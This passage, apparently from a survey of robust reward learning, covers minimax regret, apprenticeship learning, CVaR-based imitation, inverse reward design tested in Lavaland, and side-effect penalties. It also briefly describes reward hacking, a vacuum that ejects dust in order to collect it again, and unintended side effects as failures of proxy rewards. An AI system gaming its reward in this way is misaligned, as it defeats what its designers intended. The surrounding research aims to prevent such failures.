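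Letting the adversary choose the rewards afresh at every step simplifies the game, but Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, warn that it gives the adversary too much power and can make the policy overly conservative. Suppose the family has two garages with the same sort of boxes, and the machine plays Bold in one and Stop in the other. If one reward function governs both garages, the largest total regret is 10. If the adversary can choose separately for each, it picks R2 for the first and R1 for the second, and the regret rises to 18. As a compromise, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes let the adversary change its choice only every *n* steps. A larger *n* gives a better policy but takes longer to compute. The problem is especially relevant to human values, because a family that is sentimental about one box is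 probably sentimental about the next.

### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

An agent that has watched somebody do the task can use that person's performance as a benchmark. In apprenticeship learning, designers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions, but they don't know the weights w. Let μ(π) be the average discounted total of each feature when the agent follows policy π, and let μ(E) be the same for the demonstrator. The return of π is then w·μ(π).

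In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed finding a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's. If w has length at most 1 and the two lists of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the two returns differ by at most ε whatever w is, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything about the weights. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that this guarantee also prevents the apprentice from doing much better than the demonstrator.

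Syed and Schapire drop the goal of matching and solve

max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ(E)),

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Copying the demonstrator scores 0 for every w, so the solution scores at least 0 and is never worse than the demonstrator under any allowed weights. This is maximin with payoffs measured from a default, and the demonstrator's policy is the default.

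Suppose a driver averages 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for safety. One alternative policy averages 0.7 on both, so its smallest advantage over the driver is 0.1, when all the weight is on safety. A faster alternative averages 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for safety, so it scores 0.1 below the driver in the same case. The agent picks the first alternative, which scores higher than the driver under every allowed weighting w.

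This gain depends on knowing that safety is good. Let *d* = μ(π) − μ(E), and suppose that both w and −w are allowed. The agent's advantage over the demonstrator is w·*d* under w and −w·*d* under −w, so the agent does worse than the demonstrator under one of them unless w·*d* = 0. If the set contains w and −w for every possible w, the agent can avoid a loss only by matching the demonstrator on every feature (*d* = 0). To improve on people without risking a loss, the agent has to know something about which changes they would consider improvements.

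If designers are unsure about the sign of only one feature, Syed and Schapire advise including it twice, once as it is and once negated. The best worst-case advantage over the demonstrator is then exactly zero, because all the weight might lie on that feature. The agent could still match the demonstrator on it and improve everything else, but this scores the same as plain copying under maximin. The designers would need to add a preference for policies that dominate the demonstrator's.

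Syed and Schapire used a driving simulator with three lanes of traffic, with features that counted speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's method produced a policy that drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior too, while Syed and Schapire's policy drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

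An observer who assumed that the second driver was competent would conclude that they enjoyed crashing. Syed and Schapire's method avoids this mistake because it uses the driving only as a score to beat, not as evidence about w. Its only information about values comes from the signs that the designers supplied. With no demonstrator at all, it learned much the same behavior, driving at medium speed without collisions. Like the earlier cap on human error, the signs exclude the reversed reward function.

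The algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. At the end, it picks one of the policies from these rounds at random and follows that policy throughout. The guarantee covers the average over this random choice. At least one of the policies must do as well as the average under the true w, but an agent that doesn't know w can't tell which one.

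### Measuring whether the evidence is good enough

Regret is the right loss for an agent that has to act, but people also learn reward functions for other purposes. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Lazzati and Metelli set up the problem so that the loss depends on the intended use. The use determines what the agent must output and how to score it if r is the true reward function:

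| Intended use | Output | Loss under r |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, perhaps in a new environment | A policy | Its regret there |
| Imitating a given policy | A policy | The gap between the two policies' returns |
| Judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another | A number | The error in that number |
| Recovering the reward function | A reward function | Its distance from r |

Most existing methods, as Lazzati and Metelli observe, take an arbitrary reward function from the identified set and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the output x whose largest loss over the set is smallest:

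min over x of max over r of L(r, x).

They call the value of this expression the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. It is the worst-case loss that remains when the agent makes its best choice. Skalse and colleagues' test shows whether the evidence is sufficient for a use, and this measure also shows how much could be lost if it is not. If the number is too large, the designers need more feedback before they deploy anything. When the output is itself a reward function, the best choice may lie outside the identified set, just as the center of a ring is not on the ring.

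Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for judging how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the set allows, *m* and *M*. The best answer is the midpoint, (*M* + *m*)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the width, (*M* − *m*)/2.

In the paper's example, a traveler on a three-lane road comes across balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the algorithm isn't given those values. It must use six pieces of feedback from her, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much better she considers always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The feedback is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary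 reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by 1.64, if its estimate fell at one end of the range and the true difference was at the other.

Halving the worst error is useful, but the range still includes zero, so six pieces of feedback don't settle whether Alice prefers steering left or right. An agent that had to choose for her could use the same range. Its regret would be at most 0.62 if it steered right and at most 1.02 if it steered left, so minimax regret favors steering right, as does the sign of the midpoint.

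Rob-ReL can do this efficiently because the two policies are fixed, which makes the difference in their returns linear in r. Finding the smallest and largest values of that difference over the set is a convex problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amount of data and the number of steps needed grow only polynomially with the size of the task. Searching for the best policy is harder because the planning loss in the table is ordinary regret. With comparisons as feedback, the task becomes an MDP with imprecise rewards, and Xu and Mannor's hardness result applies. Lazzati and Metelli name this narrow scope as their main limitation, and they don't expect one simple algorithm to cover every use.

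The proof also assumes that some reward function satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin ξ, and the bound on the data needed quadruples each time ξ halves. Feedback that a demonstrator is exactly optimal leaves no such margin, because regret can't fall below zero, so the designers have to allow the demonstrator some error. In the example with Alice, the algorithm was given the exact policies, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test how well Rob-ReL works with limited data.

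### Weighting the worst tail

The methods so far treat a far-fetched reward function exactly like a probable one. An agent with probabilities can take a middle course between the average and the worst case by looking at the average over the worst part of the distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the probability. For a return X that depends on which reward function is true, it equals

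max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)),

where the best σ is the cutoff at which the tail begins. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximize a blend of this and the ordinary expected return:

λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR.

Suppose the machine gives R1, under which the boxes hold junk, a probability of 90%.

| Action | Expected return | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 5% |
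|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 5.3 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Bold | 8.2 | 1 | −8 |

Bold's worst 20% of cases consists of the 10% in which it destroys keepsakes and another 10% in which it succeeds, so the average is 1. If only the worst 20% counts, the machine picks Careful. As λ rises, it switches to Bold at about 0.34. If only the worst 5% counts, those cases all fall within R2, and the machine picks Stop, as maximin would.

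CVaR is also a worst case over a range of probabilities, like the rules that Gilboa and Schmeidler studied. It equals the lowest expected return over all beliefs in which no reward function's probability is more than 1/(1 − α) times its original value. With the 20% tail, the probability of R2 can rise from 10% to as much as 50%, and with the 5% tail it can rise to 100%.

The machine's choice still depends heavily on the prior. If it had initially given R2 a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the average of the worst 5% would be 6.4 for Bold and 4.6 for Careful, and the machine would empty the garage. Where two reward functions predict the same behavior, Armstrong's argument applies, and watching the family for longer cannot correct the 1%.

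Brown and colleagues draw a sample of reward functions from the agent's distribution and solve the problem as one linear program. This takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. The hardness result doesn't apply because they judge a policy by either its plain return or its advantage over a fixed demonstrator, neither of which requires computing a new optimal policy for each reward function.

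In one test, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, and the cost rises as a machine ages. A policy that maximizes expected return never replaces parts. With λ = 0 and a tail of 1%, the policy always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two middle stages of aging. Intermediate values of λ removed most of the extreme losses for a small reduction in expected return.

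The second test is closer to the problem of unknown values. In a grid of white and red cells, the agent sees one demonstration that crosses only white cells, so it can infer that red is probably worse but not by how much. From a corner that the demonstrator never visited, the shortest way to the exit goes through red. With λ = 0, the agent considers only the tail, and it avoids red completely if it measures its advantage over the demonstrator. If it measures plain return instead, it takes a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells may also carry high penalties and a long detour crosses many of them. As with maximin, the result depends on the baseline the agent uses.

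Brown and colleagues' policies outperformed two standard methods on both expected return and CVaR. One of these, a later algorithm by Syed and others that guards against the worst case, avoided red but took an indirect route to the exit because it was designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals. However, the researchers scored all the methods on the same distribution of reward functions that their own method used for optimization. The comparison therefore shows that the optimization works, but not that the distribution was right. The researchers also state that their method doesn't guarantee safety.

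### Larger problems

A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, need neither because they improve a policy through trial and error. They run the current policy, score each run under every sampled reward function, and identify the reward functions in the worst tail. They then adjust the policy, giving those reward functions extra weight. The extra scoring takes computing time but requires no more runs.

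In one of their tasks, a simulated robot was supposed to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of a gray border. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of human-controlled runs. The better runs tended to spend more time in the white area, so the average reward function rewarded being there about as much as collecting trash. A robot that maximized this average collected 1.6 pieces per episode. But many of the sampled reward functions penalized being in the white area, so just staying there scored badly under the least favorable ones. The robust robot collected 8.4 pieces and almost never entered the border. Here hedging made the robot more useful as well as safer, because collecting trash was the only behavior that scored well under all the likely reward functions.

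In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The sampled reward functions gave this region rewards ranging from −1 to +1. Their average happened to be positive, so an arm that followed the average spent 13.5 steps per episode there. The robust arm spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target.

Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ on two tasks, which was 0.8 for the trash robot and 0.3 for a boxing video game. For the arm, they used 0.15. These values are far apart, and someone who doesn't know the true reward function has no test scores for tuning λ. Putting too much weight on the tail can also make training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had both a worse expected return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

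More recent work extends the theory and applies it to other kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) proves that a policy-gradient method converges for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) keeps only the lowest few value estimates from a collection of models, but these models describe the environment rather than human preferences.

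For language models, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single cautious score from a distribution over reward functions. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward model.) If r is the uncertain reward of a response, the cautious score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

A smaller β gives more weight to the reward functions that score the response badly. In the garage example with a 10% chance of keepsakes, the formula gives 5.9 for Bold and 5.0 for Careful when β is 10. When β is 2, it gives −3.4 for Bold and 3.1 for Careful. Javed and colleagues had tried a risk measure of this kind in place of CVaR and got similar results.

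Like a probability-weighted sum, such a score is a reward function, so training on it doesn't require solving a game or linear program. But the score is computed separately for each response, so different reward functions can dominate the scores of different responses. The adversary in the two-garage example could also switch reward functions in this way. Applying the formula to each response can never give a higher total than applying it once to the policy's average reward, and it gives a lower total whenever the reward functions give low rewards to different responses.

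## Inverse reward design

Designers often give a machine a single written reward function to follow. The identification problem remains, because the written function is a proxy that may differ from the reward the designer intended. It can leave out something that matters, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food. This kind of failure is called a negative side effect. The proxy can also reward the wrong thing, which is called reward hacking. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for each gram of dust it collects may eject the dust and collect it again.

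*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a company that makes robots to tidy living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with sample rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. The final reward function is good evidence of what the engineers want in rooms like those, but poor evidence of what they would want in a room with something new in it.

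People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, just as an agent using inverse reward design considers what other reward functions the designer could have written.

### From a proxy back to the true reward

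Suppose the reward for a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ). Here φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w lists the weight of each feature. Write w̃ for the proxy's weights, w* for the true ones and M̃ for the training environment, which is an MDP without its reward function. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the behavior that the proxy produces in M̃. The model of the designer is

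P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Designers are more likely to write a proxy if the behavior it produces in training is good by their true standard. β measures their skill. At β = 0 they write proxies at random, and at high β they nearly always write one that produces excellent behavior in training. The formula is the same as for a noisily rational demonstrator, except that the person's action is now the choice of a reward function.

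Bayes's rule turns the model around:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ denotes the feature counts that proxy would have produced.

Suppose a robot in training can reach its target by crossing six cells of dirt, or by a shortcut with two cells of dirt and two of grass. The proxy subtracts 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell. The dirt path then costs 6 and the shortcut 8, so the robot takes the dirt path. One candidate for the true reward has the same weights as the proxy. Another subtracts only 1 for grass, so its shortcut costs 4. Both candidates give the dirt path a total of −6, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same for both, and the difference between them lies entirely in Z(w). Assume that half of all possible proxies would send the robot along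 the dirt path and the other half along the shortcut. With β = 1, a designer who holds the first candidate writes a proxy of the dirt-path kind with probability

exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.88.

For the second candidate, the figure is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)), or about 0.12. The proxy therefore favors the first candidate by about 7 to 1, because a designer who didn't mind grass could have done better.

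With only two possible behaviors, Z(w) can be calculated in one line. In general, though, the designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behavior each would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

The first draws a finite sample of proxies w₁, w₂, …, finds the feature counts φᵢ that each produces, and sums over those:

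Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ).

The extra term uses φ_w, the feature counts of a robot that optimizes the candidate w itself. *Inverse Reward Design* adds this term because it worked better in practice. It probably helps by limiting how likely a candidate can look. Since φ_w comes from the best behavior available under w, the ratio exp(β w·φ̃) / Ẑ(w) is at most exp(−β × regret), where regret is how far the proxy's training behavior falls short of that best behavior, judged by w. Without the term, a candidate could look very likely just because the sample happened to contain no behavior that scores highly under it.

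The second approximation compares the proxy's behavior with every trajectory possible in training, whether or not any proxy would produce it:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This amounts to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy reward, treats that behavior as β observed demonstrations, and infers a reward function from them. A higher β represents more trust in the designer. A written reward interpreted this way therefore has the same ambiguities as demonstrations from a single environment.

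### A terrain the designer never tested

A third candidate agrees with the first about dirt and grass but subtracts 100 for each cell of lava. The training environment contains no lava, so this candidate also gives the proxy a probability of 0.88. The odds between the first and third candidates therefore stay at their prior value, as with Armstrong's R and −R. A better designer or a longer period of testing on dirt and grass would not change them.

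The weight that the proxy gives lava makes no difference either, because the proxy enters the formula only through its behavior in training. This protects the robot when a designer forgets lava and leaves its weight at zero. But if a designer deliberately writes a penalty of 100 for lava and then tests only on dirt and grass, the robot ignores the penalty. The remedy is to define the training environment more broadly. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that M̃ can stand for the places where the engineers tested the robot, or for the situations they imagined while writing the proxy. Under the second definition, the penalty counts if the designer thought about lava, but the robot needs to know what the designer was imagining, which is harder to record than a list of tests. Hadfield-Menell added that designers tend to choose test environments that show what they care about, and that the model leaves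 this information out.

A robot that knows lava's weight is uncertain may still enter the lava. Suppose the direct route to the target in a new environment crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. The robot knows everything else, and a sample from its distribution contains three weights for lava: −10, 0 and 10.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at 10 | Average | Worst |
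|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward goes straight through the lava. The reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward of a trajectory ξ is E[w]·φ(ξ), its reward under the average weights. This doesn't depend on how much the candidates disagree. In this example the average weight of lava is 0, which makes it look better than dirt. A robot that plans for the worst sampled reward function takes the detour.

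Hadfield-Menell conceded on AXRP that the first robot may not be making a mistake, given what it believes. For all it knows, the red cells could be magic carpets that carry it to the target. People avoid unfamiliar terrain because they think disasters are more likely or more extreme than windfalls, and a prior could include this belief. Such a prior would need a heavier tail on the bad side. As the interviewer pointed out, making extreme values more likely in both directions would not help, because the good and bad extremes would still cancel. Hadfield-Menell regards worst-case planning as a way to get the effect of a heavier bad tail without specifying it.

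The prior still determines how cautious the robot is. If the detour were 15 cells long, its total of −15 would be lower than the direct route's worst total of −13, and even the cautious robot would cross the lava. The robot's caution also depends on the sample size. If the prior is a normal distribution, the lowest of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a thousand is about 3.2 below. Increasing the sample to improve accuracy therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

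### The worst trajectory or the worst step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of worst-case planning over sampled weights wᵢ. One picks a single worst reward function for the whole trajectory, and the other picks a new one at every step:

max over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

max over ξ of Σₜ min over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step *t*. Suppose the new environment also contains ice. One sampled function gives lava −10 and ice 10, and the other gives lava 10 and ice −10. A route with one cell of each and two cells of dirt totals −2 under both functions, so the whole-trajectory version prefers it to an eight-cell detour over dirt. The per-step version charges 10 for the lava and 10 for the ice, gets −22, and takes the detour.

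This is the kind of adversary that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes warned about. Nevertheless, the per-step version proved much more reliable in Lavaland, the test environment described below. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of reward functions. The per-step version needs one function in the sample that penalizes lava and one, possibly different, that penalizes ice, while the whole-trajectory version needs a single function that penalizes both. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar features and each sampled function independently penalizes each feature with probability one half. A sample of fifty functions will almost certainly include a penalty for every feature, but there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of the fifty penalizes all ten. The per-step version's extra pessimism makes up for reward functions that the sample missed.

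The per-step version is also easier to compute. Each state has a fixed worst reward, so the robot can solve an ordinary MDP with those rewards. The whole-trajectory version requires a linear program like those used for apprenticeship learning.

### A point on which every candidate agrees

Hadfield-Menell recalled on the AXRP podcast that the first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed", and that the reason took a long time to find. It failed because maximin's choice of plan can change when a constant is added to one of the reward functions, and the evidence doesn't determine those constants. The sampling algorithm let them drift at random, so the robot planned for whichever function had drifted lowest.

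The solution was to measure rewards from a reference point, an outcome to which every candidate must assign the same value. The choice also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell's words, "you have to say what to do in that case", because the robot cannot work it out from evidence it doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

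| Reference point | How it sets the zero | What the robot does when very unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The starting state has zero reward under every candidate | Stays where it is, or tries to |
| Training behavior | The feature counts φ̃ from training have zero reward under every candidate | Tries to reproduce the mix of features it met in training |
| Other trajectories | Subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ from each candidate's totals | Picks a trajectory that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate |

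The logarithm in the last row acts as a smoothed maximum over everything the robot could do. Subtracting it shows roughly how far a trajectory falls short of the best one available, so this choice resembles minimax regret.

Training behavior worked best as the reference point in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like those from training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. However, they compared reference points on maps that contained lava, which a designer who has never thought of lava couldn't do.

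### Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid on which a robot moves north, south, east or west over dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but writes and tests the proxy on a map with no lava, made up of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered any lava cell, and compared robots that used each of the two approximations of Z(w) with one that followed the proxy literally.

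In the simplest condition, the robot has a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The proxy gives lava an arbitrary weight, so a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design learns nothing about lava's weight from the proxy, so it plans for the worst case and goes around.

The second condition tests reward hacking with two sensors, each of which reports grass, dirt or target. Suppose the training evidence shows that a target is worth 10 and grass −2. Because the sensors always agree during training, the evidence can't show how those values divide between them. On the test map, the first sensor reports lava as grass and the second reports it as a target. Lava is worth −2 if all the weight is on the first sensor and 10 if all the weight is on the second, whereas a real target is worth 10 either way. Worst-case planning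 therefore sends the robot to the cell that both sensors report as a target. The literal robot may head for the lava if its proxy relies on the second sensor and the lava is closer.

Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in both conditions, but the literal robot also stayed out of lava in more than half of its runs. The map has so little lava that a robot can miss it by luck. If the lava cells were scattered independently, a ten-cell path chosen without regard to lava would avoid them 60% of the time.

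The remaining conditions are more realistic because no feature identifies the terrain. Each cell produces 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on its hidden terrain type. The designer, who has forgotten that lava exists, wants a target to score 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, the designer collects 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and fits a linear function from the raw numbers to these scores. The familiar terrains constrain only some combinations of the 50 weights. Lava produces different numbers, so reward functions that give the same scores to dirt, grass and targets can give lava very different scores. Some penalize it heavily, so worst-case planning avoids it, even though neither the designer nor the robot has any concept of lava. The results were about as good as in the first two conditions.

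In the other version, the designer trains a classifier that labels each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy scores the labels. The robot entered lava much more often under every method. The classifier must give lava one of the three familiar labels, and it has a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target, which the literal robot then seeks out. Inverse reward design also does worse, because the training behavior now depends on labels that are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The robot has to find linear weights that approximate this behavior and also detect how uncertain they are. Many real systems process their observations before scoring them, so this weakness is likely to matter outside Lavaland.

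### Gold, colors and repeated mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If a test map contained a giant pot of gold, the robot would be as uncertain about gold's reward weight as about lava's, and planning for the worst case would lead it to avoid both. Adjusting the planner can't make the robot avoid lava and collect gold, because the proxy contains no information that distinguishes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer, using its uncertainty to decide what to ask about.

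The prior must also include the true reward function, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. In their pictures, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. With pure colors, yellow is the sum of red and green, so under any linear reward function

reward of target = reward of lava + reward of grass.

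If a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every linear reward function that ranks targets above grass gives lava a positive reward, so the robot would assign zero probability to lava being bad. Planning for the worst case would not keep it out of the lava because, as with the empty dairy shelf, the true reward function is outside the set.

The model of the designer is simple too, treating errors as random slips that have no consistent direction and get rarer as their consequences get worse. A designer who habitually forgets about pets, or underestimates how much people mind noise, doesn't fit this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed studying biased designers and running experiments with people, since all the proxies in Lavaland came from a simulated designer.

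### Collecting more than one proxy

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a version with human designers. Engineers usually look for one reward function that works in every training environment, and fixing the behavior in one often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate proxy w̃ᵢ for each environment M̃ᵢ, and then combined them:

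P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) ⋯

A reward function keeps a high probability only if it explains every proxy reasonably well. The result resembles the overlap of the three clinicians' intervals, but with probabilities instead of hard limits.

In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the rewards for five grid worlds, and in another, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, designing the proxies separately took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single reward function and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of the reduction in regret may have come from treating the proxies as evidence about the intended reward, rather than from designing them separately, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward function. The separate proxies still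 led to significantly less regret.

In further experiments, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, people had to consider every trade-off at once, as in the usual process, and with only two there was little to work out. When fewer reward functions produced the desired behavior in an environment, people took longer to find a proxy, but the regret afterwards was lower because the environment ruled out more candidates.

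The participants did not have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers showed them the desired path and asked them to reproduce it. The formula also assumes that the mistakes in different proxies are independent, so if a designer makes the same mistake in every environment, the robot becomes more confident in that mistake with each proxy. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the distribution, and they acknowledge that this disregards the remaining uncertainty. Their method makes designers more efficient, but the robot still values a terrain that appears in none of the environments at its prior average.

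### Letting the robot choose the next test

If some environments are more informative than others, the robot can look for them. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat reward design as a repeated process in which the designer writes a proxy, the robot proposes a new environment, and the designer revises the proxy to work there too. The robot picks the environment with the largest expected gain in information,

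H(w | proxies so far) − E[H(w | proxies so far and the next one)],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. An environment in which all the likely candidates recommend the same behavior would teach the robot little. It therefore tends to propose environments where the candidates recommend different things, and there the current proxy often fails.

He and Dragan used a driving simulator in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane. The reward function had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and steering effort. They compared their method for choosing environments with choosing at random and with choosing the ones that looked hardest, those with cars and obstacles close by. With simulated designers, their method led to the lowest regret. One environment it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but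 made the car crash.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Because there was no true reward function to compare against, they counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Their method again performed best. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, so a test that searched only for violations would have overlooked them. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

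The robot can propose only environments that its simulator can generate. He and Dragan note that it may fail unexpectedly if the real world is drastically different from the simulator. If nobody has programmed lava into the simulator, the robot will never propose a map with lava. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the robot must plan under every sampled reward function in every environment it considers. Active inverse reward design has the designer compare proxies instead, and the later project *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* builds on it.

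### Mud instead of lava

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness et al., 2021) adapts the idea to a simulated four-wheeled robot in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. The robot learns from demonstrations instead of a proxy reward. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Each terrain could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The method computes the probability of each function, then measures how uncertain each terrain's weight is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it gets its average weight. This produces a single reward function, so the robot doesn't need to plan against a whole sample of them while driving.

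The researchers ran each method five times in three scenarios. These are the shares of time spent in mud:

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| New method, nearly uniform prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| New method, prior that favors some terrains | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The standard method left the weight of mud at its starting value of zero because mud never appeared in the demonstrations. The demonstrator avoided grass, which lowered the weight of grass to −0.30, so the robot preferred mud. Avoiding mud made the path 63% longer in the second scenario with the nearly uniform prior, but added little to its length in the other two.

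In these results, however, the robot stayed out of the mud because the allowed weights ran from −2 to 1, which made an unknown terrain bad on average. This fits Hadfield-Menell's remark that a pessimistic prior can have the same effect as worst-case planning. The rule for uncertain terrain did not apply to mud, because Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 and the uncertainty about mud was 0.98 with the nearly uniform prior and 0.80 with the other. Mud therefore got its average weight, which was −0.69 with the nearly uniform prior and −1.25 with the other. With a threshold of 0.95 and the nearly uniform prior, the rule would have applied to both mud and grass. Both would have received −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

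## Conservative planning around a default

The methods so far plan against some description of the rewards that could be true, and their guarantees fail if the true reward isn't in it. Other methods do without the description. The designers choose a default, an action or policy they think is acceptable, and the agent pursues its written reward while limiting how far it departs from that default. (Syed and Schapire's apprentice also had a default, the demonstrator, but it needed a set of allowed weights to improve on it.)

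### Keeping options open

A robot that has to cross a room quickly might walk through a vase, and a robot that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

r(s,a) − β · d(s_now, s_default).

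Here d measures how far the current state is from the one the default would have produced, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Making the omelette is worth the penalty, but saving a few steps by walking through the vase is not.

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the default state. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability measures how much the agent has closed off:

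d = average over all states s of max(0, reach(s_default, s) − reach(s_now, s)).

reach(x, y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, γ^*n* if the agent needs *n* steps to get from x to y, and 0 if it can't get there. In one of the tests, the shortest path to a goal pushes a box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer path pushes it aside. The agent can't exactly undo either move, so the first measure charges the same for both, and the agent took the shortest path. With relative reachability it took the longer one.

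Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a list of auxiliary reward functions and penalizes any change in how well it could do on them. The agent maximizes

R(s,a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅),

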